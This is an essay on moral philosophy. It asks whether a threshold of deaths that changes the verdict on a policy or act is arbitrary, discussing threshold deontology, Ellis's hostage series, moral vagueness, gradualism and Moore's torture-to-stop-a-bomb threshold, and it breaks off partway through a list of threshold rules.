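# Can a number of deaths make a policy unjustifiable? Moral thresholds and whether they are arbitrary

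## What a threshold of deaths is and what would make it arbitrary

A threshold of deaths is the number of deaths, or the level of risk, at which the moral verdict on an act or policy changes. Most people's views commit them to one, even if they have never put a figure on it. Almost nobody thinks a government may confine a whole country to its homes to prevent two deaths, but many people think it may do so to prevent two million. If both judgements are right, the verdict changes somewhere in between, and we can ask where and why there. Philosophers usually study the problem through invented cases about hostages and hidden bombs, but governments face it when they set speed limits, approve vaccines or respond to an epidemic.

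People ask two questions about thresholds of deaths. The first is how many deaths must be prevented to justify a restriction or harmful act, such as confining a country's population or torturing a prisoner to find a bomb. The second is how many deaths a policy may cause or allow before it becomes indefensible, when those deaths come with something people want, such as fast roads or a water supply.

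Stelzig's *Deontology, Governmental Action, and the Distributive Exemption* (1998) gives an example of the second kind. New York was digging a water tunnel on which 24 workers had died, and the figures Stelzig used implied another 42 deaths before it was finished. Stelzig thought the figures questionable, and the city counted 19 deaths in the first stage. The city went on digging, and few people thought this wrong. Yet if a cave-in had trapped a single worker, the city would have had to stop any work that seriously endangered that person, almost regardless of the cost. The 42 expected deaths are statistical deaths, meaning that a planner can predict them without knowing who will die. So the answer to the second question seems to depend on more than the number of deaths.

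### Constraints, and when they give way

Whether the number of deaths that justifies a restriction also makes it wrong not to impose it depends on the moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. On this view, if confining the country has a better outcome than leaving it open, then confinement is right and leaving it open is wrong, so the same number of deaths both permits and requires the restriction. Under other theories, the two numbers can differ. A government might be permitted to impose a restriction at 50,000 expected deaths but required to impose it only at 500,000.

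Consequentialism judges acts only by their outcomes, and the standard objection to it is that it permits too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a well-known case in which five people will soon die without transplants, and their surgeon could get every organ they need by killing one healthy patient. If the killing has no further effects, consequentialism implies that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient. People who reject this conclusion accept a constraint, which is a moral rule against doing something to a person even when doing it would produce a better outcome. Theories built on such rules are called deontological.

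The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave constraints an unusually strong form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he held that one person may not kill another even to stop a third person from committing three murders. His reason was the separateness of persons. When I give up something now for a larger benefit later, I bear the loss and enjoy the gain. When some people lose so that others gain, the losses and gains fall on different individuals with one life each, and sacrificing one of them for the rest uses that person. Nozick (1974) maintained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the state is not exempt, since what people may not do to one another limits what they may do through a government.

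Absolutism is the view that some constraints hold however many deaths result from keeping them. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Most people cannot accept this. Stelzig imagines a terrorist about to launch a salvo of nuclear missiles at China who can be stopped only by killing several innocent hostages, and thinks it undeniable that one may kill them. Anyone who agrees, but still thinks the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient, accepts threshold deontology, the view that constraints hold until the consequences of keeping them become bad enough. For example, a threshold deontologist might say that one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. Some writers set the same threshold for all wrongs, and others set a higher one for graver wrongs.

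Nozick did not choose between these positions. In a footnote on page 29 of the book, he leaves open whether constraints yield when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology remarks that Nozick acknowledges such catastrophes "perhaps inconsistently". The worry is serious because calling something a catastrophe on the ground that many people die requires aggregation, which means adding up harms to different people, and the separateness of persons was supposed to cast doubt on doing that. The philosopher John Taurek rejected such sums, arguing that harm to two people is not twice as bad as harm to one, since nobody suffers both harms. On that view, there is no total harm for a threshold of deaths to measure.

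Few deontologists accept the consequences of denying that numbers count, though. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and pulling a lever would send it towards one instead. If numbers do not count, the fact that more people would die on the first track gives no reason to pull the lever. Worse, if the trolley were heading for the one, there would be no reason not to send it towards the five. Most deontologists therefore need an account of why numbers matter that explains why a catastrophe can justify what is normally forbidden, without implying that the surgeon may kill one person to save five.

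Confining a country restricts what people may do, and it need not injure anyone in the way that killing or torture does. Some threshold deontologists apply thresholds to permissions too. People are ordinarily free to pursue their own projects even when they could do more good by doing something else, but on this view they lose that freedom once using it leads to dire enough consequences.

### Crossover points and jumps

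A threshold can arise in two ways, and much of the dispute about arbitrariness turns on which of them is at work.

Take some invented numbers. A restriction imposes burdens equivalent to the loss of 1,000,000 life years, and each death it prevents saves 10 life years. Suppose that nothing else matters. The verdict then flips where the two sides are equal:

1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 deaths prevented.

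Below that figure the restriction does more harm than good, and above it more good than harm. This crossover point is a threshold that results only from weighing harms against benefits. The 100,001st death prevented adds ten life years to the balance, just as the first and the 70,000th did. It differs only in coming just after the running total reaches zero.

A jump is a sudden change, at the threshold, in which reasons count or how much they count. Suppose the same restriction would infringe a right against confinement, and that this right rules out weighing life years gained against life years lost until 500,000 lives are at stake. If the restriction would prevent 499,999 deaths, it would save 4,999,990 life years, about five times as many as it would take away, and it would still be wrong. If it would prevent one more death, it would be permissible. Preventing that death saves only ten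 life years, like preventing each of the others, but a surplus of about four million life years now justifies confining the country, when almost the same surplus did not before.

The number alone is not enough to tell which kind of threshold it is. Someone who weighs everything, but counts the burdens of confinement five times over because the state imposes them, will also arrive at 500,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology reports an argument that threshold deontology, in the version where the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, yields the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask what would happen if the confinement were half as burdensome. The weigher's figure would fall to 250,000, while a threshold set by a right that blocks weighing below 500,000 deaths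 would not change.

Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, uses a similar contrast in a debate about how much people should have. On one account, which Timmer takes from the philosopher Liam Shields, there are two reasons for benefiting someone. One weakens as the person gets richer while the other stays constant, and the threshold lies where they weigh the same. On another account, a reason disappears at the threshold, as the reason to lift someone out of poverty does once they are no longer poor. The first threshold is a crossover point and the second is closer to a jump. Timmer adds that the reason for helping can stay the same while the rule for sharing out benefits changes, so a jump need not involve a new reason.

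People who weigh harms against each other face the problem of thresholds too, not only people who accept constraints. Harms come in degrees, but a government either imposes the restriction or does not, so weighing also produces a number of deaths at which the verdict changes. Weighing explains that number, but the explanation is only as good as the weights. If each death counts for twice as much, the crossover point falls from 100,000 deaths to 50,000. The figure of 1,000,000 life years also depends on a weight. Suppose it came from confining 60 million people for two months, which makes 10 million years of life under confinement, and assuming that such a year is worth a tenth less than an ordinary one. If it is worth a fifth less, the loss is 2,000,000 life years and the crossover point rises to 200,000 deaths. A critic who called the threshold arbitrary can therefore make the same objection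 to the weights, by asking why the reduction should be a tenth and not a fifth.

I think the weigher can still give a somewhat better answer, because we can apply a weight to other decisions and see whether the results are acceptable. If a weight of a tenth is right for two months of confinement, it should not look absurd when applied to a prison sentence or a quarantine. We have fewer ways to check a free-standing threshold. But a set of weights could be consistent across all these decisions and still be wrong.

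### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarizes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's basic worry as the claim that adding thresholds to deontology is "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, argues that deontologists cannot give a satisfactory account of the cut-off. The word "arbitrary" can express at least three complaints, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, distinguished two of them when he claimed that certain restrictions on the conduct of war are "neither arbitrary nor merely conventional".

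A threshold may be arbitrary because its level lacks sufficient justification, which is the definition Floris and Timmer (2025) adopt in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. Their example is a rule that a being matters morally if it has autonomy to at least degree 5, when nobody can say why 5 matters and 4 or 6 does not. They contrast this with water, which can be cold or very cold, but chemistry explains why it freezes at one temperature and not a degree higher. A threshold deontologist who names a thousand lives must likewise explain why the number is not nine hundred or two thousand. Once the weights are in place, they explain where a crossover point falls, but a jump needs some further reason for the change to come at that number.

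A threshold may instead be vague. A vague term has clear cases on either side but no sharp boundary between them. Some people are plainly tall and others plainly short, but for many in between there is no fact about whether they are tall, however carefully one measures them. The classic example is the ancient Greek puzzle of the heap, or sorites. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. If we keep adding grains one at a time, it follows that even a million grains are not a heap.

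The same reasoning applies to deaths. Preventing two deaths does not justify confining a country. One more death cannot make the difference between an unjustifiable confinement and a justifiable one. So three deaths do not justify it, nor do four, and after 1,999,998 steps neither do two million. The argument also works backwards. If two million deaths do justify confinement, and one fewer death never makes the difference, then two deaths justify it too. Since the conclusions contradict each other, something must be wrong with the step from each number to the next, but it is hard to say at which number it fails.

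Someone with exact weights can say which death makes the difference. The assumption that one more death never matters fails at the crossover point, just as one more gram can tip a balanced scale without being heavier than any other gram. But real weights are not exact. If we can say only that the burdens of the restriction equal somewhere between 500,000 and 2,000,000 life years, then at ten life years per death the crossover point lies somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 deaths, so someone who weighs deaths against burdens has a grey area too.

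Many philosophers think vagueness is harmless, but Floris and Timmer disagree for two reasons. First, they argue that a grey area has edges, which are as unexplained as a sharp line would have been. If the edges are vague too, they argue, the grey area would spread over the whole scale. This seems too quick to me, since nobody can say exactly where the borderline cases of baldness begin, yet plenty of people are clearly not bald. Their second reason is stronger. Vagueness is tolerable when little depends on it, as when a parent lets a child play outside until it gets dark, but a great deal depends on whether a being has moral status, or on whether to confine a country or let people die.

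But Timmer rightly points out in an earlier article that we rarely need to know exactly where the line is. After the tsunami of December 2004, nobody had to settle the definition of basic needs to know that many survivors lacked them. Likewise, two deaths and two million deaths are clear cases wherever the threshold falls. Only the numbers in between are difficult, though the hard decisions may involve those numbers.

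Finally, a threshold may be arbitrary because someone chose it by convention from a range of defensible values. Floris and Timmer give the example of the voting age. Three is plainly too low and thirty plainly too high. Argument may narrow the range to between 16 and 21, and then a legislature simply has to pick. Nobody claims that 18 has a special property that 17 lacks, so it would be odd to object that it has none. The legislature can defend its choice by showing that the number lies within the range and that having a single public number is better than deciding case by case. A fair objection would have to dispute one of those two claims.

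A government could defend a published limit on risk, or a death rate that triggers restrictions, in the same way. Officials would know in advance what to do and would find it harder to bend the standard when it was inconvenient. But a 17-year-old who misses an election can vote in a later one. If a limit on deaths could just as reasonably have been half as high, the choice between the two figures may decide whether some people live. Floris and Timmer's objection about stakes therefore applies with much more force here than to the voting age.

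## Murdering one person to save hostages: the argument that every cut-off is arbitrary

The complaint that a threshold's level has no explanation is easiest to examine when only the number of lives at stake changes. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* sets out a 1992 argument by the philosopher Anthony Ellis that uses such a case. Terrorists have kidnapped someone and will kill that person unless you murder somebody else. Most people who accept constraints think you must refuse. Now suppose they have hijacked a plane with 400 people and will blow it up unless you commit the same murder. Many of the same people now think you may do it, and some think you must.

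Ellis fills the gap with a series of acts. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so the verdict must change somewhere in between. Ellis asks where it changes, and why there. He complains that writers who like the view often admit that this question needs an answer but don't give one.

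A consequentialist who counts only deaths doesn't face this problem. Act 1 swaps one death for another, so it makes no difference, and from Act 2 onwards the murder leaves more people alive. The consequentialist is comparing deaths with deaths and needs no weights, but the threshold deontologist thinks that a murder counts for more than one death, and has to say how much more.

### Four propositions that cannot all be true

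Ellis thinks that threshold deontology seems to commit people to all of the following:

1. At some number of people saved, the murder stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Nobody can specify that number without being arbitrary.
3. That number, if there is one, marks the line between right and wrong.
4. The line between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Together, the first three claims imply that the line between right and wrong is arbitrary, which the fourth denies. Ellis treats the third as undeniable, so the remaining options are to find a non-arbitrary cut-off, accept an arbitrary one, deny that there is a cut-off, or live with the contradiction.

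Ellis only briefly considers accepting the contradiction. Some people take Wittgenstein to have held that a contradiction does no harm until it has some bad effect. But deontologists claim that constraints are a rational response to facts, such as the fact that people are rational agents, and it is hard to see how an inconsistent set of beliefs could be such a response. The hostage series also simplifies cases that have really occurred, and a moral theory that cannot be applied to such cases is in serious trouble.

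### Good judgement and hidden numbers

Suppose someone sets the cut-off at ten deaths because ten deaths are far worse than two. Nine deaths and three hundred deaths are also far worse than two, so this is no reason to choose ten over nine or three hundred.

More often, people appeal to judgement. They admit that no formula settles these cases, but think a wise person who considers everything relevant will reach a suitable decision. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric". The wise person need not be able to explain the decision, but there must be an explanation, so something about the case must bear on whether one murder outweighs thirty deaths. Saying that the wise person weighs the murder against the deaths only restates the problem.

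This demand seems too strong as a general rule. A parent who breaks a promise to a friend in order to look after a sick child is comparing two very different things, and we don't usually think the comparison is meaningless just because nobody has supplied a theory of it. But we trust such judgements partly because people make a lot of them, see how they turn out and hear from those they let down. Nobody has that kind of experience with deciding whether to murder someone to save hostages. So even if good judgement can compare unlike things, we have little reason to trust it on whether the threshold is 20 hostages or 200.

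One reply is that there is an exact number but we can't know it. Ellis compares this with the belief that a fetus becomes a person at one precise moment, perhaps because God makes it one then, though we don't know when. He thinks this belief is false but intelligible, because there might be things about being a person that we don't understand. Suppose, though, that the hostage cut-off comes at Act 27. We already know what is at stake in Act 26 and in Act 27, and it is hard to imagine a further discovery that would show why 27 people are enough and 26 are not. Ellis concedes that this doesn't show the idea of an unknowable cut-off to be incoherent, but he thinks we can hardly make sense of what the missing reason would be.

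### Why the weighing is supposed to be impossible

Ellis thinks the number of hostages that would justify the murder must be arbitrary, because the wrongness of the murder and the badness of the deaths can't be measured on one scale. For a deontologist, murder is intrinsically wrong, meaning that its wrongness doesn't come from its consequences. The case for saving the hostages is all about consequences. Without a common scale, nothing can fix the number at which the two balance.

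There are two ways to accept this. You might hold that neither consideration outweighs the other, in which case you are required both to refuse and to save the hostages, and nothing resolves the conflict. Or you might be an absolutist and say that the constraint always takes priority. Threshold deontologists can't accept either position, because they think that one death does not outweigh the constraint but 400 deaths do. Ellis thinks that they want a crossover point without the common scale that would produce one.

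Ellis illustrates the use of a common scale with a driver who breaks the speed limit on deserted roads to get a heart attack patient to hospital. People will disagree about how serious the emergency has to be. But speed limits exist to reduce the risk of death and injury, and the driver is also trying to prevent a death, so everyone knows what kind of evidence would help settle the disagreement. Ellis thinks the hostage case has no such common scale.

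The argument is weakest where it infers that a wrong that doesn't come from consequences can't be weighed against them. Many people think it is wrong to break a promise even when no harm results. The same people think you may break a promise to return a book today if that is the only way to save a drowning child, and that a solemn promise takes more to override than a casual one. If they are right, a reason that doesn't come from consequences can still be stronger or weaker than one that does. Ellis could reply that these comparisons are unexplained too. But then his argument threatens our judgments in nearly every ordinary conflict between keeping a rule and doing good, and most people will be surer that saving the child matters more than returning the book than they are of any premise about common measures.

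Absolutists may face this problem too. Ellis points out in a note that killing someone who unjustly threatens your life is not murder, while killing someone to stop him standing on your gouty foot is. Absolutists therefore need to say how serious a threat must be before killing the person who poses it no longer counts as murder, and it is hard to find an answer that doesn't depend on consequences.

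### Murder as the lesser wrong

A threshold deontologist can't just accept that the line between right and wrong is arbitrary. Ellis thinks that some moral theories can allow this, and his own proposal does. But the threshold deontologist claims that the murder becomes right because enough people would otherwise die. If the number is arbitrary, that claim is false, since something other than the badness of the deaths determined whether the murder was right. Letting each of us decide how many deaths are enough doesn't help, because we would each face the same question.

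Other defenders say that the murder is always wrong, but that you sometimes have to commit it anyway. This has some appeal, because someone who murders one person to save 400 still seems to owe something for the wrong, such as an apology or compensation. Others say that murder is always wrong, but that letting enough hostages die is a greater wrong. Ellis replies that neither version solves the problem, because we still have to say at what number of hostages you have to commit the murder, or at what number refusing becomes worse than murdering.

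### A change with no cut-off

The most popular defence is that there is no exact cut-off because the boundary is vague. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2014) treats moral thresholds that seem to have no precise location as a standard kind of ethical vagueness. On this view, Act 1 is clearly wrong, Act 400 is clearly right, and the acts in between change gradually from wrong to right.

Ellis thinks this defence needs wrongness to come in degrees, and it isn't obvious that wrongness does. If a wrong act is a forbidden act, there may be no degrees of it, since the law forbids theft just as much as murder. He answers that murder is still more serious, as the police and the courts show by how they treat it, and that we could call this seriousness a degree of wrongness. Mason, in *Degrees and Demands*, goes further, arguing that morality's demands themselves sometimes come in degrees. The defence also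 needs the series to be smooth, without a last wrong act followed by a first right one. Ellis suggests that we could always find a case in between. Between Act 56 and Act 57, for example, there is murdering someone to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel.

Deontologists have not usually described their view this way. Nagel gave fifty deaths as an example of an evil large enough to override the prohibition on murder, and called it a threshold. Nozick later wrote that he had not pictured the transition as smooth, and compared it to the sudden changes studied in catastrophe theory, which the previous section called jumps. But Ellis sees no reason why a deontologist could not accept a gradual change.

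Ellis objects that a gradual change is no easier to explain than a sudden one. Someone who says the murder gradually becomes right between 50 and 60 hostages has to explain why the range isn't 7 to 20, just as someone who says it becomes right at 57 has to explain that number. Making the ends of the range vague doesn't supply a reason either. If we wanted an exact line between red and orange, we would have to choose it arbitrarily, but the range we chose from would not be arbitrary, since we couldn't put the line in the middle of the blues. Ellis thinks that in the hostage case the range is arbitrary too.

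Ellis argues that wide agreement among speakers settles which shades count as red but can't settle what is right, because a person must be able to judge that the whole group is mistaken. If everyone agreed on a cut-off of fifty and no one could give a reason for it, he thinks the agreement would be a bizarre mystery and we would learn nothing about morality from it.

Ellis is right about narrow ranges. Anyone who says "between 50 and 60" claims to know that saving 45 people is too few to justify the murder and saving 65 is enough, and nobody seems able to know that. But a defender of vagueness can claim only that one or two people are too few, that a city of a million is enough, and that cases get harder the further they are from either end. The verdicts at the two ends have support because people are more confident of them than of almost any moral theory.

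Ellis anticipates part of this reply. He says that he accepted even the verdicts on Act 1 and Act 400 only for the sake of argument, and that a range from 1 to 400 is as arbitrary as any other. But if we must disregard unexplained verdicts, we have no reason to believe that murdering one person would be right even to save everybody else on Earth. Ellis rejects absolutism because it "simply strains moral belief", and so appeals to an unexplained verdict too. It is hard to see why he may rely on such verdicts and his opponents may not.

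Agreement can play a similar part. It can't make fifty the right number, but it could be evidence about roughly where the boundary lies, in the way that several independent witnesses are evidence about what happened. (Surveys of where people actually put the threshold belong with the torture cases.)

The objection still shows that the boundary needs an explanation. Confident verdicts can show that it lies somewhere in a wide range, but not why it lies there rather than ten times higher. Anyone who compares unlike things has this difficulty, including the weigher who has to say how much worse a year of confinement is than an ordinary year. But a consequentialist who counts only deaths doesn't have it in the hostage series, which is a real advantage.

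### Whether the vagueness is in the world

If the threshold deontologist's best answer is that the boundary is vague, the kind of vagueness matters. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, uses a series much like the hostage one. It is wrong to amputate someone's arm to save one life and permissible to do it to save a billion, and there seem to be borderline cases in between. Schoenfield argues that this vagueness lies in the world if a strong form of moral realism is true, on which moral truths hold necessarily and don't depend on how anybody thinks or talks. Vagueness in the world would remain even for beings who knew everything and had a perfect language for describing reality.

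The argument works by ruling out the alternatives, one of which is that the vagueness lies in our words. "Bald" is vague because nobody settled how many hairs it allows, and if people used the word a little more generously, it would apply to a few more heads. If "permissible" were vague in the same way, facts about usage could help settle what is permissible. Schoenfield imagines a couple who agonise over whether it would be permissible to end a pregnancy at 150 days, and who find their answer in a linguist's survey of how their community uses the word. This is absurd if moral facts don't depend on how people talk. It would be just as absurd to use such a survey to decide whether to murder someone to save thirty hostages.

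Perhaps, then, small changes in usage don't affect what "permissible" refers to. In that case something else must fix its meaning, such as its role in deciding what to do. If exactly one property fits that role, the word has a sharp boundary and there is no vagueness to explain. If the facts don't settle which property fits, even a perfect speaker would face borderline cases, so the vagueness lies in the facts.

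The other alternative is that a sharp line exists and the vagueness is our ignorance of where it falls. In the best-known version, the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that baldness ends at an exact number of hairs. We can't know the number, because tiny shifts in how people use the word would have changed it. But this explanation assumes that usage fixes the boundary, which a moral realist has to deny. On a different version, something like a lottery determines which exact property a vague word picks out. Schoenfield asks why the result of a lottery over a word's meaning should motivate anyone to refrain from an act.

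The remaining position for a realist is that there is an exact number of hostages at which the murder becomes justified, and that we are ignorant of it in the ordinary way, as we are of the number of stars. Schoenfield accepts that this is compatible with realism and objects only that it isn't an account of vagueness, since it implies that there is no vagueness. This is the hidden-number view again, and it faces Ellis's objection that we can't imagine what the missing reason would be.

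Schoenfield says that Ellis's objection, and a similar one by Larry Alexander, depend on the nature of moral vagueness. If the vagueness is in the world, the threshold that Ellis and Alexander call arbitrary may not exist. That would refute the claim that some exact number turns a wrong act into a right one, but it wouldn't explain why the grey area lies where it does. The argument is also conditional on realism being true and some moral boundaries being vague. Schoenfield doesn't defend vagueness in the world, and says that people who find it unacceptable may prefer to give up realism or deny that morality is vague.

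Ellis and Schoenfield both start from the premise that the way a community talks can't determine what is right. Ellis concludes that the analogy with colours fails and that the range is arbitrary. A realist can agree that the analogy fails but deny that the range is arbitrary, because on the realist view a boundary may lie in a certain region whether or not anyone can say why.

### Acts that are partly right and partly wrong

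All the positions so far assume that an act in the middle of the series is either right or wrong, or else that there is no answer. The philosopher Martin Peterson rejects this assumption and, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, defends gradualism, the view that a single act can be somewhat right and somewhat wrong. This goes further than the widely accepted claim that murder is more wrong than speeding. Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism*, defends the standard view, on which rightness has no degrees, against the charge that it leads to sudden leaps in moral verdicts.

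Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, reconstructs and rejects a new argument for gradualism that Peterson gave in 2025. The argument starts from "dutilitarianism", the view that both consequences and duties make acts right or wrong. Threshold deontologists hold a view of this kind. Peterson asks how to combine a utilitarian and a deontological theory into a single ranking of acts, and treats the two theories like voters whose preferences must be combined into a group decision.

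The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. Peterson's version sets four conditions for a theory that combines others. It must rank all acts in a consistent order. Its ranking of any two acts must depend only on how the original theories rank those two. If the original theories all prefer one act to another, it must too. And no original theory may be a "dictator", whose strict preferences always prevail. Any combined theory that meets the first three conditions has a dictator, which Peterson thinks defeats the purpose of a compromise. He recommends dropping the requirement that the combined theory rank every pair of acts. This allows for acts in a grey area, which he argues are best understood as partly right and partly wrong.

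Seidel replies that a dictator in Arrow's sense need not control the verdicts, because the condition requires only that they coincide. A person whose vote always matches the election result might control the election, or might be a good predictor. Similarly, a combined theory might always agree with utilitarianism, yet some acts might be right under the combined theory because they respect a duty and right under utilitarianism for a different reason. Seidel adds that the two kinds of theory can be combined in many ways. Even if each combination has a dictator, it might be a utilitarian theory in some and a deontological theory in others, so dutilitarianism as a family could still be a compromise.

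This answers Peterson's claim that the compromise is incoherent, but it does little to help a threshold deontologist. A combined theory that always agrees with utilitarianism permits you to murder one person to save two, and one that always agrees with absolutism forbids it even to save 400.

Arrow's framework also leaves out the information that a threshold depends on. In both Act 2 and Act 400, the utilitarian ranks murder above refusal and the absolutist ranks refusal above murder. A method that uses only these rankings, and treats every pair of options alike, must give the same verdict in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we need to know how much worse refusal is in Act 400 and how that compares with the wrong of murder. Ellis and the threshold deontologist disagree about whether anyone can make that comparison, so the theorem can't settle their dispute.

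Gradualism does avoid the odd result that one extra hostage turns a serious crime into a duty, because the murder becomes only slightly more right with each person saved. But a gradualist has to say how right each act is, and explaining why murdering one person to save fifty should be right to degree 0.4 is no easier than explaining why the cut-off should be fifty. The agent also has to decide what to do, and Peterson's rule for the grey area is to choose at random, with odds that match the degrees of rightness. If the murder were right to degree 0.4 and refusing to degree 0.6, the agent would commit it with a probability of 40 per cent. It is hard to believe that anyone could justify this to the victim.

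### How far an act lies from the threshold

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also rejects vagueness as a defence. Floris and Timmer think that theories of moral status need thresholds but that those thresholds are arbitrary, and they conclude that less should depend on them. If nobody can say why the line for autonomy is at degree 5, nobody can justify treating a being at 4 very differently from a being at 6. On their "moderate discontinuity view", a large difference in status is defensible only between beings that are far from the line on opposite sides.

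Floris and Timmer write about which beings matter morally and how much, but their view could be extended to numbers of deaths roughly as follows. Suppose we say that murdering one person is justified if it saves at least 50 hostages, and admit that we can't defend 50 over 40 or 60. Then murdering someone to save 49 can't be a terrible crime if murdering someone to save 51 is plainly justified. The two acts must be nearly equal morally. Murdering someone to save three people can still be gravely wrong, because three is far below any threshold we would seriously consider.

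This suits blame, punishment and the strength of an excuse, which all come in degrees. A court could treat someone who murdered to save 49 hostages much like someone who murdered to save 51, and both very differently from someone who murdered to save three. But the choice itself has no degrees, because the agent must either kill the victim or let the hostages die. A moderate view can therefore make the agent's guilt depend less on an arbitrary number, but it can't do the same for whether the victim or the hostages survive.

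The extension also has a drawback for deontologists. The moderate view already allows an ordinary crossover point, since the reasons for and against the act are nearly equal just above and below it. It does not allow a jump, because two almost identical acts on either side would differ enormously morally, and only the threshold would explain the difference. Someone who accepts the moderate view therefore has to give up Nozick's idea of a sudden transition and let the constraint weaken gradually.

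### Ellis's legal model

Ellis thinks that absolutism and consequentialism are both too hard to believe, and he wants to keep a position between them while accepting some arbitrariness. He suggests modeling moral requirements on the law, though he describes this as only a hint of a theory.

The law prohibits murder, with no exception for saving hostages. If terrorists often began to demand a murder in exchange for hostages, we might want a more complicated statute, and its drafters would have to specify how many hostages would justify an exception. Ellis thinks they would do this as legislators do in many other areas. The law's aim would determine roughly where the number should fall, but nothing would determine the exact number within that range, so they would simply choose one, and it would be arbitrary only in the way that the voting age is.

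Ellis then proposes that morality is continuous with the law. He thinks moral requirements have the same source and aims as the law, and are the rules left over when we take away those that courts and police can enforce. A moral threshold could then be partly conventional for the same reason a legal one can. But he has to give up the idea that murder is wrong simply because of its nature, which is what made the constraint deontological. The proposal also fails if the law's aim is to enforce a morality that already contains thresholds, because the original problem would then return.

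How much this explains depends on whether an aim fixes the range. If the only aim is to have as few people killed as possible, the statute should permit the murder to save two hostages, unless permitting it would encourage more kidnapping. That gives a range, but it is the one a consequentialist would choose. Most of us would also want the law to protect people from being killed for the benefit of others. If the statute has both aims, its drafters have to decide how many lives that protection is worth, which is very close to the question Ellis thought deontologists couldn't answer. They would at least be comparing two things the law is meant to achieve, and could look at what each number would do in practice. Ellis says in a note that if the aim doesn't determine where to put the number, it won't matter where we put it, but it would matter a great deal to the person whose murder the statute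 permitted.

The hostage case also shows why a legislature might decide not to name a number. Terrorists could read the statute and learn exactly how many people to seize. Ellis mentions an alternative, which he says Britain already follows with some prohibitions. Under it, the law keeps an absolute ban but deals leniently with people who break it in extreme cases. The courts would still have to decide how extreme a case must be, but they could do so after the event, so kidnappers wouldn't know the threshold in advance.

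## Torture to stop a bomb: attempts to say where the threshold lies

Ellis's argument leaves threshold deontologists needing to explain where the line falls. Those who try often use a different example. Someone has hidden a nuclear device, and ten, a thousand or a million people will die unless you torture an innocent person, perhaps a relative of the bomber whose suffering would make the bomber reveal where it is. The victim has to be innocent because many people think a bomber has a weaker claim not to be hurt.

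The American legal philosopher Michael Moore took up the problem in 1989, in a law journal article that discussed the interrogators of Israel's General Security Service. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes Moore as a threshold deontologist, who thinks that good enough consequences can permit and perhaps require the torture of an innocent person, especially if they avert something horrible rather than just make people better off.

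Moore put the threshold so high that, in his view, almost none of the real decisions interrogators face, and perhaps none, would reach it (quoted in Cook 2017, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*). On this view, the ban on torturing the innocent would in practice be as firm as an absolute one. Moore also borrowed the philosopher Joseph Raz's image of a dam. Just as water can rise behind a dam without spilling until it reaches the top, the number of deaths at stake can grow without changing what you may do until it reaches the threshold.

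The dam analogy suggests a jump, but it doesn't help us decide whether the threshold is arbitrary. Engineers choose a dam's height based on the water it has to hold back. If the constraint against torture is instead high for reasons of its own, as deontologists think, we still need to know what those reasons are and how high they make it.

### What "more stringent" has to mean

In a 2018 chapter, Moore answers Alexander's complaint that thresholds are an ad hoc addition to deontology. He argues that the constraint against torture takes priority below the threshold because the obligation not to torture is more stringent than the obligation to save two people. When a million people are in danger, the obligation to save them is more stringent. On this account, the more stringent obligation takes priority on both sides of the threshold, so no exception is needed.

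The rule is empty if "more stringent" just means "the one that prevails". It would then mean only that you may not torture until the obligation to save lives prevails, and we wanted to know when that happens. Moore recognizes this and says we need an account of stringency, for both kinds of obligation, that doesn't assume the answer.

Such an account has to measure stringency by something we can judge before we know what to do about the bomb. Alexander and Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology mentions that we punish some wrongs more than others, and that this makes most sense if some duties are more stringent. This suggests comparing someone who tortures a stranger for no good reason with a guard who could save people by sounding an alarm but can't be bothered. We can then ask how many people have to die before the guard has done something as bad as the torturer.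 If the answer is about 200, we have some reason to think the two obligations are equally stringent at about 200 lives, and we have reached that figure without thinking about bombs.

The test isn't very good. Part of what we condemn in the guard is indifference, and someone who refuses to torture an innocent person need not be indifferent to the people who die. Our judgements about the guard may also be as unclear as our judgements about the bomb. But unlike a circular account, the test could conflict with what a threshold deontologist says about torture.

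Moore's later account also changes what kind of threshold this is. If the obligation to save lives already has some strength below the threshold but is outweighed, then the threshold is the crossover point where the two obligations are equally strong, rather than the jump that the dam analogy suggested.

### Four rules for the same bomb

Even if we could measure stringency, we would need to know whether and how the threshold changes as the wrong gets worse. On the simplest view, it is fixed, so saving the same number of lives justifies any wrong. On a sliding scale, justifying a graver wrong requires saving more lives. The encyclopedia entry's example is that stepping on a snail should take less justification than stepping on a baby.

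In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina write thresholds as mathematical functions to build constraints into the cost-benefit analysis that economists apply to law. An additive threshold requires the good an act does to exceed the harm by a set amount, while a multiplicative threshold requires the good to be at least a set number of times the harm.

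Suppose interrogators can save 1,500 people only by torturing two innocent relatives of the bomber. Suppose also that being tortured is as bad for the victim as dying, so that both harms can be counted in the same unit, and that every rule uses the figure of 1,000.

- A fixed threshold of 1,000 lives permits the torture, because 1,500 people are in danger.
- A sliding threshold might be 1,000 lives for torturing one person. If torturing two people is twice as grave, the threshold rises to 2,000, and the torture is wrong.
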